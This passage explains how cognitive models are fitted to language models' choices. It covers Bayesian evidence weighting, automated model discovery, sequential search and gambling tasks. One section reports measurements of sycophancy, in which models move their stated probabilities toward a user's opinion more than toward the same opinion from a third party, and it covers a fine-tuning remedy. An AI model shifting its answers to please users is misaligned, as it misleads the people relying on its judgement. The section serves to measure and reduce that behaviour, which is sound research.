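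Suppose a system always names A after four or six Ns and always names B after five, and the evaluator runs the same number of trials for each. A model that assumes more Ns can only make A more likely would fit these choices best by predicting A half the time after four or five Ns and every time after six. The evaluator would then mistakenly report that the system is noisy, even though it always gives the same answer to a given problem. Running each prompt several times would reveal the mistake, and so would comparing the predicted and actual choice rates for every combination of prior and sample.

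A more flexible formula could account for these choices, but Mu and colleagues did not use one because they had too few observations to fit it reliably. They also rejected the hypothesis that the parameters were stable for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024), though less strongly for GPT-4o, the more advanced model. When the shared model fails in this way, the evaluator can still report decision efficiency but needs a better model for the weights and the noise parameter. Misspecified models of a system's goals raise a similar problem.

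### Letting language models write the models

Language models can now search for better models of behaviour. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called GeCCo, which gives a language model a task description and some people's choices. The language model writes three candidate programs, GeCCo fits them to a second group's choices, and the best program goes into the next prompt. After ten rounds, the researchers test the best program on a third group. They used open models with 70 or 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families.

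GeCCo's best programs scored better on average than the best published models in four areas. The scores below use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Like the AIC, it penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better.

| Area | Published model | GeCCo |
|---|---|---|
| Decision making | 52.0 | 39.4 |
| Learning | 85.2 | 78.0 |
| Planning | 437.4 | 432.5 |
| Working memory | 275.2 | 267.3 |

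The improvement in planning was not statistically significant. In decision making, the new program used one parameter to move between three strategies, while the published model needed four parameters to cover them. Simulated choices from the programs also resembled people's choices.

Rmus and colleagues then tested GeCCo on artificial data from known models. It recovered two simple decision strategies and a learner with two learning rates. But when the artificial learner tended to repeat its choices, GeCCo wrote a similar program in which the values of options decayed over time. The two mechanisms can produce much the same behaviour, so fit gives the search little basis for choosing the right one.

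A search can also find programs that score well for bad reasons. The model-writing system of Kwon and colleagues removes redundant parameters and rejects programs that use information the person could not have had, such as the choice the program is supposed to predict. When the researchers removed both safeguards from one version of the search on a planning task, the average BIC improved from 221 to 158. This was not a real gain, because almost 18 percent of the accepted programs gave different outputs for the same inputs, 2.5 percent used the choice they were predicting, and the scores varied widely between runs.

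With the safeguards in place, and starting from standard models, the system of Kwon and colleagues lowered the BIC from about 255 to 221 in planning, from 76 to 74 in learning and from 62 to 56 in memory. It used Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024. All five of its runs on each task ended with a valid program, compared with three out of five for GeCCo. On the memory task, GeCCo's valid programs scored about 838 on new participants, compared with 56 for the newer system. Overfitting may explain part of this gap, because GeCCo scored candidates on the same choices it had used to estimate their parameters. The comparison also favoured the newer system because its search had used the same procedure as the final test, which estimated parameters from the first half of each person's choices and scored the second half.

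The new programs can change the psychological conclusion as well as the fit. In the learning task, the standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. The program that Kwon and colleagues describe has a single learning rate and explains the differences by how quickly people forget options they haven't chosen. It predicts that the longer people have ignored an option, the longer they will take to return to it once it becomes the best. A new experiment could test this.

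Two programs can predict the same choices, and removing redundant parameters doesn't help to choose between them. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) calls this a key challenge for automated search and suggests adding constraints. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tried one such constraint in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*. They recorded 72 people thinking aloud while choosing between gambles, then ran GeCCo with and without the transcripts, using Llama-3.1-70B. With the transcripts, the best program fitted held-out choices better for 60 percent of participants, and for 69 percent it belonged to a different class of model. Some of these changes may reflect chance variation in the search, because Xie and colleagues do not report how often two searches without transcripts would disagree. The evaluator could use a language model's written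 reasoning in the same way, although that reasoning may not determine the model's choices.

Programs can also describe errors that no set of weights would capture. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model tried to reproduce it by editing a few lines of a program for the correct rule. It succeeded for about half of the wrong answers from people and about half of those from open-weight reasoning models.

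The programs for people's errors in one set of puzzles were 19 percent shorter than the correct programs, which suggests that people oversimplify the rules. The editing procedure tends to shorten programs, so the researchers also ran it on correct answers, where it shortened them by only 5 percent. Without that comparison, they would have overstated how much people simplify. The search also found a median of two different programs for each human error it could reproduce. To choose between them, an evaluator could test the same person or AI system on a new grid where the programs give different answers.

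## What fits show about how language models weigh evidence

OpenAI's models went from well below human performance on the cage task with GPT-3.5 to slightly above it with GPT-4o. The fitted weights help explain the improvement, but some conclusions drawn from them are much better supported than others.

### Three versions of ChatGPT

Mu and colleagues gave the models the six-ball task from the Wisconsin experiment. The cages were the same as in California, but the roll of a ten-sided die determined which one was used, with a prior for cage A of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7. They sent each trial as a separate request. In the prompt, they told the model that it could earn money for correct decisions, described the cages and the die, gave the result of the draws, and invited it to explain its reasoning before naming a cage.

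The researchers treated each version of ChatGPT as a school and each temperature setting as a student. The analogy is loose, because human students may reason in different ways, whereas changing the temperature only makes the same model's output more or less random. It is therefore not very surprising that the researchers found three types among the human students but only one each for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

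The table shows each agent's decision efficiency and its accuracy, meaning how often its choices matched the ideal reasoner's. The last three rows give the expected scores of some very simple agents, assuming the four priors come up equally often.

| Agent | Efficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) | 84.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 97.5% | 85.5% |
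| Students | 96.5% | 81.9% |
| Ignores the prior | 95.0% | 74.0% |
| Ignores the sample | 92.4% | 81.0% |
| Tosses a coin | 71.1% | 50.0% |

GPT-3.5 would have done better if it had ignored the balls and always named the cage that the die favoured. GPT-4's efficiency was only one point above that of an agent that ignores the prior, so an efficiency of 96 percent is weak evidence that a system uses both sources of information. GPT-4o's lead over the students was also one point, a little under twice its standard error.

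All three models are long out of date. Mu and colleagues also ran a limited test of o1, a later reasoning model, and found an efficiency close to 100 percent. Newer models would probably do as well. If so, we could infer very little about their beliefs from their choices on this task.

### Ratios of weights and levels of belief

In the fitted logit, GPT-4 gave the prior more weight than the sample, and GPT-4o weighted them almost equally. A test did not reject the noisy Bayesian model for GPT-4o.

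These comparisons depend on the ratio of the weights, which the choices constrain fairly well. The sizes of the weights are again weakly identified. For both models, the best fit was at the low end of the ridge described earlier, with weights close to zero and very little noise. An evaluator can therefore report that GPT-4 relied too much on the prior in this task, but not that either model was underconfident.

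Stated probabilities provide better evidence about levels of belief. Mu and colleagues also gave the models Holt and Smith's task, in which the agent sees up to four draws and reports the probability of one cup. They measured how much of the variation in the reports the correct posterior could explain:

| Agent | Efficiency | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4 | 93.0% | 41.8% |
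| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 88.0% |
| People | 96.0% | 63.5% |

GPT-3.5's reports were almost unrelated to the right answers. GPT-4o's median reports were nearly identical to the ideal reasoner's, which supports interpreting its choices in the cage task as Bayesian. Its lead over people was also clearer here, at more than four times the standard error.

GPT-4 showed the opposite bias in this task, giving the prior less weight than the sample. The two tasks differ in the number of draws, the contents of the containers and the form of the answer, and the data don't show which of these mattered. GPT-4's overweighting of the prior in the cage task is therefore a poor guide to how it treats prior odds elsewhere.

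### What the written reasoning adds

Mu and colleagues also looked for errors in the models' explanations. They had another model, o3-mini, grade 500 of each version's answers to the six-ball task. The table shows the share of answers with each error.

| Error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the prior | 82.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Miscalculated the likelihood | 70.0% | 67.8% | 13.6% |
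| Miscalculated the posterior | 98.4% | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| Gave a final answer that contradicted its reasoning | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.6% |

GPT-3.5 usually ignored the prior, but that alone can't account for its low score. It lost 15 points of efficiency, while an agent whose only fault is ignoring the prior loses just 5. Faulty arithmetic probably explains much of the rest. In one published answer that ignored the prior, the model correctly calculated the two likelihoods as 8/729 and 1/64 but wrongly ranked the first higher, so it chose the wrong cage even going by the likelihoods alone.

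GPT-4 almost always took the prior into account but got the likelihood wrong in about two thirds of its answers. This suggests another explanation for its fitted weights. If a language model uses the correct prior but its calculated likelihoods often bear little relation to the sample, its choices will follow the prior more closely than the sample. The fitted weight on the prior may then be too high, even if the model combines the prior and its calculated likelihoods exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

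GPT-4o's remaining errors don't fit the logit's account of noise very well either. In 17 of the 50 answers that a human grader checked, GPT-4o had left the posterior as a fraction, often one with many digits, and 7 of those 17 ended with a choice that contradicted the fraction. At most one of the 33 answers with decimals had this kind of error. In the logit, errors depend on how evenly balanced the evidence is, but these seem to depend on how the model wrote the number down. Asking for decimals might remove most of these errors, and the old noise parameter would then be wrong for the new prompt.

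These counts are approximate. In a check of 50 GPT-4 answers, o3-mini found calculation errors in 64 percent and the human grader found them in 82 percent.

Changing the story from bingo cages to ponds of fish did not significantly change accuracy, which went from 63 to 69 percent for GPT-3.5, 85 to 83 for GPT-4 and 94 to 92 for GPT-4o. With only 100 trials per model, the test would probably have missed a real change of five points, so it rules out only a large dependence on the familiar wording.

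### Evidence that arrives in stages

The cage model puts one weight on the whole sample, so it cannot show whether an agent treats early and late evidence differently. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which independent pieces of evidence arrive does not affect the posterior. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* tested whether order affects language models, using legal cases in which they decided over three rounds whether to convict. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, but these two saw only some of the cases.

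All the models departed from Bayes' rule, even when the prompt told them to follow it. They tended to discount weak evidence that came late and contradicted stronger evidence from earlier rounds. These newer models may do the arithmetic of the cage task correctly and still weigh evidence badly when it is presented as an argument. An evaluator could test for this by fitting a separate weight for each round in the shared model and presenting the same evidence in different orders.

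### Correlation and slope

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports two measures of the same updates, and they give different impressions. In one example, the researchers recorded the probabilities a model gave to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as endings to a sentence about the speaker's favourite author, before and after adding the statement "I prefer reading social observers." The observed update is the change in the log odds of the two names. The expected update is the log likelihood ratio, which they calculated from the probability the model gave to the same statement after each author's name. For an ideal reasoner, the two updates are equal.

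The researchers made 6,460 such comparisons for each model. The correlation between observed and expected updates was 0.48 for a version of GPT-2 with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion. Across five model families, the correlation rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. The slope of observed on expected updates was only 0.35 for the small GPT-2 and 0.48 for the large Qwen. All of these were base models, trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

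A correlation measures how consistently stronger evidence goes with larger updates, and a slope measures how large the updates are. If a model always updated half as much as it should, the correlation would be 1 and the slope would be 0.5. The rise in correlation is therefore good evidence that larger models update more consistently, but it does not show that they update enough.

The slope corresponds to b1, the weight on the evidence in the logit. An agent can move too little from its prior because it gives the evidence too little weight or the prior too much, and *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) points out that the pattern alone does not show which has happened. Suppose the prior odds favour Shakespeare by 4 to 1 and the evidence favours Austen by 4 to 1. An ideal reasoner ends with even odds. An agent that ends at 2 to 1 for Shakespeare may have given the evidence a weight of 0.5 or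 the prior a weight of 1.5. With even prior odds, the first agent would favour Austen by 2 to 1 and the second by 4 to 1, so varying the prior distinguishes them. The study compared many pairs with different priors, so its slope should mostly reflect the weight on the evidence, provided the priors and likelihood ratios did not vary together.

The low slopes may still exaggerate how far the models fall short of updating fully. The expected updates come from the probability of one exact sentence, which is a rough measure of how strongly a model treats the evidence as favouring one author. Random error in that measure pushes the slope towards zero. If half the variance in the measured likelihood ratios were error, an agent that updated perfectly would have a slope of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.71, which is close to the large Qwen model's result. The researchers say it is unclear why every model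 seemed to update too little, but suspect it is related to the evidence sentences being far less probable than the names.

### Combining text and images

An agent with two sources of evidence should rely more on the better one. Ma and colleagues gave language models four estimation tasks. In three of them, the models got a text description, an image or both. One of these three was to judge the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. Each prompt also included earlier trials and the model's own answers to them.

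The researchers fitted three main types of observer to the answers:

- The linear observer multiplies the stimulus by a constant and adds another constant.
- The static Bayesian observer takes a weighted average of the stimulus and a fixed prior mean.
- The sequential Bayesian observer, a Kalman filter, keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way towards each new stimulus.

For the sequential observer, the size of the move depends on uncertainty:

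new estimate = old estimate + K × (stimulus − old estimate), where K = P / (P + r)

P is the observer's current uncertainty, expressed as a variance, and r is the variance of its measurement noise. P falls after each observation, then rises by a fixed amount, q, before the next, because the quantity being estimated may have changed. If q is half of r, K settles at one half, and each new estimate is then midway between the previous estimate and the new stimulus.

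Static Bayesian observers and linear observers are hard to tell apart. A static Bayesian observer that puts 80 percent of the weight on the stimulus and has a prior mean of 0.5 gives the same average answers as a linear observer that multiplies the stimulus by 0.8 and adds 0.1, though the linear observer need not have any belief about likely values. Ma and colleagues therefore relied on changes in the fitted weight on the prior, rather than on a good fit under one condition.

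Their consistency score uses five changes to the task that should increase this weight, such as including more earlier trials. Each change scores +1 if the weight rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls, but 0 whenever the weight ends up above 0.9, because the stimulus then has almost no effect on the model's response. With three tasks, total scores range from −15 to 15. More accurate models generally scored higher, although two of the less accurate ones, Gemma 3 4B and Phi 4 Multimodal, also did fairly well.

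The score ignores the size of each change, because an accurate model may need to adjust only slightly. That is reasonable, but a model can then get the maximum score with adjustments far too small to help. Chance also affects the score, since a model whose weights rose or fell at random would typically score about four points above or below zero.

When a model has both text and an image, a separate measure of efficiency compares its error with that of an observer that weights each source by the inverse of its variance. If the typical error is 1 with text alone and 3 with the image alone, the best weights are 90 percent for text and 10 percent for the image, which reduce the error to 0.95. Equal weights give an error of 1.58, which is worse than using text alone.

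GPT-5 Mini, from 2025, had this problem most clearly in the path task. Its answers from text were nearly perfect, so it should have given the image almost no weight, but it gave it too much. However, when one source is nearly perfect, even a small weighting error greatly lowers efficiency. If the typical error were 0.1 with text and 3 with an image, giving the image a weight of 5 percent would reduce efficiency to 56 percent, although the answers would still be very good.

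Llama 4 Maverick had a lower error than the weighted average, but this does not mean it beat an ideal reasoner. The weighted average is the best rule only under certain assumptions, including that the observer combines the two estimates linearly. A more flexible model fitted Llama's combined answers better.

### Rules and similarity in the number game

Agents can also differ in which hypotheses they consider before seeing any evidence. In the number game, a player sees a few numbers from 1 to 100 that share a hidden concept and judges which other numbers belong to it. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared existing human data with answers from o1-mini, a small 2024 reasoning model, on 255 sets of examples.

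The Bayesian model includes two kinds of concept: rules, such as even numbers or powers of two, and intervals, such as 20 to 30. A parameter called the rule bias sets how much of the prior probability goes to rules. The likelihood favours small concepts, because each example is more probable under a smaller concept that contains it. For example, 2 and 8 are both even numbers and powers of two, but there are 50 even numbers up to 100 and only six powers of two from 2 to 64. The likelihood ratio is therefore (50/6)², or about 69 to 1, in favour of powers of two. The model's prediction for a new number is an average over all the concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

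The fitted rule bias was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. Taken at face value, o1-mini never considered intervals. But the Bayesian model fitted o1-mini much less well. The researchers measured misfit on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with fitted rule bias | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The maximum likelihood model has no prior and picks the concept that makes the examples most probable. Its advantage for o1-mini came largely from sets with a single example. After seeing only 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of 5, while o1-mini mostly accepted 15 alone. The maximum likelihood model does the same, because the smallest concept that contains 15 is an interval with one number in it. A rule bias of 1 excludes that interval, so the two fits conflict about what o1-mini was doing. It is safer to conclude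 that o1-mini needed more examples than people before it generalised. The difference between rule biases of 0.9 and 1 means less, because it comes from a model that describes only one of the two agents well.

Part of the contrast may come from averaging. The researchers averaged the answers of at least nine people, but for the model they averaged ten runs of a single system. If each person picked one concept and different people picked different ones, the average would look like one person weighing many concepts at once.

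### When the evidence is a user's opinion

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. Evaluators often measure it by stating a user's opinion and checking whether the model's answer moves towards it, but some movement may be reasonable because an opinion can be evidence. Suppose people predict an outcome 60 percent of the time when it is going to happen and 40 percent of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an ideal reasoner that starts at 50 percent should move to 60 percent when a user predicts the outcome. If a model moves to 70 percent, only the last ten points are excessive.

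Nobody knows how reliable a typical user's opinion is, so *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses a control. A model gives a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion from a named third party, and then with the same opinion from the user. The change from the first probability to the second shows how the model responds to the opinion itself. Any further change depends on the opinion being the user's, and the paper counts it as sycophancy. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a particular country.

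The table gives the changes in log odds when the models stated a probability directly.

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Further effect when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

An increase of 1.16 would raise a probability from 50 to 76 percent, and one of 0.07 would raise it to just under 52 percent. Without the control, a test of GPT-4o mini would have shown a total change of 0.40, five times the part that depended on the user.

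The control could make sycophancy look smaller or larger than it is. Mentioning a third party who holds only one view may hint that the user shares it, so the first column may already include some sycophancy. But users may know more about their own situation than a stranger does, in which case an ideal reasoner would give their opinions extra weight.

Atwell and colleagues also compare each model with a Bayesian baseline built from its own answers. They elicit a prior and the probabilities of some evidence if the outcome is true and if it is false, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior consistent with those answers. With no opinion in the prompt, the typical gap between the calculated posterior and the model's own was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gaps rose to 42 and 50 points when the question was how many times out of ten the model would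 call the outcome true, so the result depends heavily on how the evaluator asks.

Such a baseline is also uninformative when a model's own likelihood ratios are infinite, as almost all were in a second study by Vitali and Banaji.

The baseline in *BASIL* accounts for the evidence but not the user's opinion, so it ignores what a reasonable agent might learn from that opinion. It is more useful for showing whether sycophancy adds to an existing error or offsets it. A user who favours an outcome pushes the model further from the baseline if it has already moved too far towards that outcome, but can bring it closer by accident if it has moved too little. For GPT-4o mini, the typical error rose by about 10 points in the first case and fell by about 10 in the second, and it hardly changed over all cases. The error rises in the first case by definition, so only the size of the rise is informative,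 but the example shows how an average can hide a large effect. An evaluator could include the opinion in the baseline by also asking the model how likely the user would be to hold that view if it were true and if it were false.

Separating the two effects also shows that a proposed remedy works less well than the user effect alone would suggest. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on whichever of its own answers were most consistent with Bayes' rule. The effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The two effects add up when a user gives an opinion, so the total change fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. The fine-tuned model had mostly stopped distinguishing between the user and a third party, and both could still influence it.

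## What fits show about memory, learning and the search for evidence

In most of the tasks so far, the experimenter decided what evidence the agent would see. An AI system working on its own also has to choose what to look at next and keep track of what it has already found. Models of tasks that require this need more parameters than the cage model, so a fit can go wrong in more ways.

### The four-button task

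Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a short game to separate how players search for evidence from how they use it. One of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time and green 10 percent. The other three show each colour half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased button. Only this final answer earns or loses points. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round, so a player who favours one button must often press another.

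Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. One green therefore cancels almost three reds. In one published game, button C showed five reds and two greens, A showed three reds and one green, and B and D each showed one red and one green. Multiplying these factors gives 0.76 for C, 1.17 for A and 0.36 for each of the others, so A has a 44 percent chance of being the biased button and C has a 29 percent chance.

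The researchers used dynamic programming over all 490,314 possible tallies of reds and greens to find the best strategy, which is to always press the available button most likely to be biased and name the most likely one at the end. This strategy succeeds in 41.7 percent of two-round games, 83.4 percent of 15-round games and 67.8 percent overall. With a weaker bias, always pressing the most likely button can be slightly worse than the best strategy.

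In a live competition, 46 people played 100 games each and averaged about 61 percent, with individual scores from 37 to 77 percent. The researchers also tested 28 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Eight of the models played at both low and high reasoning effort.

### Measuring the search without a fitted model

The researchers measured where players lose accuracy by keeping each player's presses but replacing the final answer with the ideal reasoner's. The sampling loss is the gap between the optimal success rate and this hybrid's, and the inference loss is the gap between the hybrid's success rate and the player's own. People lost 1.5 percentage points in sampling and 5.8 in inference, while the eight reasoning models at high effort lost 5.1 in sampling and 2.9 in inference.

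Raising the effort from low to high cut the inference loss by 10.9 points and the sampling loss by only 3.0. The inference loss was larger to begin with, but it also fell more in proportion, by about 79 percent compared with about 37 percent. The sampling loss fell less even though the model wrote more tokens while searching. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each press and 2,000 to 5,000 before each final answer.

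Even careless pressing produces useful evidence in this game, so a sampling loss of 5.1 points is more serious than it may sound. GPT-5 at low effort pressed buttons almost without regard to what it had seen and lost only 7.3 points as a result. The gap between people and the reasoning models is 3.6 points, about half that loss. Every language model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant for all except Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort.

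### Memory, gain, sharpness and habit

Guiomar and colleagues then fitted one model to every player. It starts from the ideal reasoner's updates. After round u, the log probability of each button changes by some amount, and Δh(u) is the list of these four changes, shifted so that they add up to zero. The player's memory after round t is a weighted sum:

h(t) = w(1) × Δh(1) + … + w(t) × Δh(t)

The weights depend on the memory parameter, β:

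- If β is zero, every weight is 1 and the memory is perfect.
- If β is positive, w(u) = exp(−β(t − u)), so old evidence fades.
- If β is negative, w(u) = exp(β(u − 1)), so the earliest evidence dominates.

The chance of pressing button j is proportional to the exponential of this score:

m × (n/T) × h_j + log ω_j + γ × (1 if j was the last button pressed) − θ × (1 if j is unavailable)

Here h_j is the memory for button j before the press, T is the length of the game, and n is one more than the number of results seen so far. The sampling gain, m, controls how strongly the evidence guides the search, and its influence grows during the game. ω represents a fixed preference for some letters, and γ represents inertia, a tendency to press the same button again. A high θ means the player reliably avoids unavailable buttons.

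The final answer follows a similar rule with the score κ × h_j + log ω′_j, where κ is the sharpness of the final choice and ω′ is a separate set of letter preferences. With perfect memory and no preferences, a player with a κ of 1 names each button with a probability equal to the chance that it is right. That player would name A 44 percent of the time in the published game. The κ of 1.71 fitted to people would raise this to 57 percent, and the 10.5 fitted to the optimal player would raise it to 99 percent.

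| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | β | m | γ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 3.76 | 0.65 | 10.51 |
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.08 | 1.74 | 0.06 | 1.71 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | −0.04 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | −0.01 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 1.99 |
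| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 11.5 | 10.4 | −2.34 | 2.04 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The model passed several checks. The researchers recovered its parameters from simulated data. It predicted held-out choices better than a baseline that uses only how often each player chooses each button, though that baseline is easy to beat. Across all players, losses in simulated games correlated with those in real games at 0.95 for inference and 0.75 for sampling. In tests that changed one parameter at a time, lowering κ increased only the inference loss, lowering m increased only the sampling loss, and distorting the memory increased both.

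The fits only weakly identified memory in players who chose almost at random, because the formulas multiply memory by m or κ before it affects choices. Centaur 8B, a language model fine-tuned on human choices, had a κ of 0.006, so its final answers carry practically no information about its memory parameter, β.

### What the parameters added

The main finding, that reasoning helped models use evidence much more than it helped them search for it, came from the sampling and inference losses and did not need the fitted model. The fitted parameters also explain the search less well than the final answer. Across the 36 combinations of language model and effort level, the sampling gain accounted for 8 percent of the variance in sampling loss and memory for 27 percent, while final-choice sharpness accounted for 63 percent of the variance in inference loss.

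The 63 percent is less informative than it looks, because sharpness and inference loss should be closely related in any sensible fit. Sharpness measures how reliably the final answer follows the accumulated evidence, inference loss measures how much accuracy a player loses by not following it, and both summarise the same final answers.

The parameters are more useful for separating players with similar losses. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, had an inference loss of 8.3 points, and gpt-oss-120b at low effort had a loss of 8.8. Both fits show nearly perfect memory and similar sharpness. But gpt-oss-120b strongly preferred certain letters, with a weight of 0.47 on A and 0.04 on D. The fit predicts that it would still be more likely to name A if it had seen three reds from D and had never pressed A. DeepSeek's preferences were much weaker. Counting answers could also reveal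 a preference for A, but the fit estimates how much evidence it takes to overcome that preference.

Although the sampling gain had only an 8 percent share, it was 1.74 for people and between 0.45 and 0.79 for the reasoning models at high effort. By this measure, evidence guided people's presses at least twice as strongly as it guided the models'. This agrees with a direct count, in which people followed the optimal pressing rule more closely than the reasoning models did.

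Some fitted values are misleading. The optimal player has no habit of repeating itself, yet its fitted inertia is 0.65, about eleven times the human value. This is probably because the model assumes that evidence gains influence gradually during a game. After one red in a 15-round game, the optimal player always presses that button again if it can. With the optimal player's fitted gain and no inertia, the model would favour that button over an untested one by only 1.3 to 1. Inertia probably makes up part of the difference. The fitting procedure also did not allow inertia below 0.05, and 11 of the 36 language-model fits were at that limit, so their true inertia may be zero.

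The fit for gpt-oss-20b at low effort has a more serious problem, because it underpredicts how often the model succeeded. A β of −2.34 gives the second result a tenth of the weight of the first and the third a hundredth. With a κ of 0.25, even a long run of reds from one button would raise the odds of naming it by less than 20 percent. A player with these values would name the biased button about 26 percent of the time, close to chance, but gpt-oss-20b succeeded in 46 percent of games. One possible cause is that the fitted model uses a single memory parameter, β, for both presses and final answers. Presses outnumber final answers by more than eight to one, so the best overall fit can describe the presses well but the answers badly. Estimating a separate β for each would test this explanation.

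### Written reasoning and activations

The published game includes written reasoning from gpt-oss-20b. At low effort, the reasoning mentions only that C was seen twice and that both results were red, and the model then answered C. Those were the first two results of the game, so the reasoning matches the fitted reliance on early evidence.

At high effort, it counted every result and correctly answered A, but it compared the shares of reds (3 in 4 for A and 5 in 7 for C) instead of applying Bayes' rule. This method would rank a button with one red in one press above a button with nine reds in ten presses, although the evidence favours the second by 22 to 1. No setting of β and κ corresponds to comparing shares, so the fit could describe the resulting errors only as noise or distorted memory.

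Guiomar and colleagues also looked for signs of the fitted memory inside gpt-oss-20b. They recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, during 50 games at each effort level. A linear formula could predict the chosen button from these activations with an R² above 0.8. In the published game, the evidence starts to favour A over C in round 11. At high effort, the activations began in round 12 to move away from the pattern typical of choosing C, and from round 14 they stayed near the pattern for A. At low effort, they stayed near the pattern for C throughout. The fitted model predicted both results.

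The link to the activations is weak support for the memory parameter. The comparison uses one game, and the activations come from the last five tokens of the reasoning, when the AI system had probably settled on a letter. If so, the activations would track its choices whatever process produced them, and any other fitted model that predicted those choices would also correlate with the activations. The researchers describe the link as correlational and suggest testing it by changing the activations directly.

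### The Iowa Gambling Task

In the four-button task, the player searches before answering, but in many other tasks each choice brings both a reward and new information. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 120 people with five language models from 2024 and 2025 on 80 rounds of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards. Two of the decks pay more per card but are worse over time because of large penalties. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did. Even in the last ten rounds, people took 38 percent of their cards from the worse decks.

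The fitted model updates the value of every deck after each round:

new value = A × old value + utility of the outcome, if the player chose that deck

A gain of x has utility x^α, and a loss of x has utility −λx^α. Another parameter sets how consistently the player chooses the deck with the highest value.

| Player | A | α | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
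| o4-mini | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

Li and colleagues call A the learning rate, but in this formula it is the share of a deck's old value that is kept each round. The models therefore forgot less than people did. After ten rounds without a new card from a deck, about 3 percent of its value would remain for the average person and about 80 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

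That difference may be weak evidence about how the two kinds of player learn. Each prompt listed the model's past choices and their outcomes, while people saw the latest result and a running total. A person with a written record might also have shown a much higher A. An evaluator would need to give both groups the same record to compare how they learn.

The other parameters show how a departure from the ideal can raise a score. A player who wants to maximise points should have an α and a λ of 1. The models' α values were closer to 1 than people's, but DeepSeek-R1 treated losses as nearly twice as important as gains. This bias pushes a player towards the better decks in this task, because the worse decks have the larger penalties. It would lower the score if the best deck had the largest penalties.

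The formula also makes it hard to tell memory from habit. A deck's value is a running total, so it grows as long as the player keeps choosing that deck and getting good outcomes. If each card were worth 1, a deck chosen every round would approach a value of 3.4 with the human A and about 45 with DeepSeek-R1's. A player who liked to stay with one deck could therefore seem to have an excellent memory. In the last ten rounds, Claude took 88 percent of its cards from one of the two good decks and o4-mini took 80 percent from the other, although the two decks were equally profitable. Habit alone can't explain these preferences, because it would have led different runs of the same model to settle on different decks.

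In a separate card-sorting task, where a hidden rule changed without warning, four of the five models made more errors from sticking to the old rule than from other causes. People showed the opposite pattern. These models may therefore be prone to persistence, and a fit should include a term for it.

### Unequal learning from good and bad outcomes

Such a term can matter a lot, as an earlier result shows. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude 1.3, a model from 2023, play pairs of slot machines in four imaginary casinos. Each machine paid 50 cents or nothing. They fitted a standard model in which each outcome moves a machine's estimated value part of the way towards that outcome. The learning rate is the fraction of the gap that the estimate moves.

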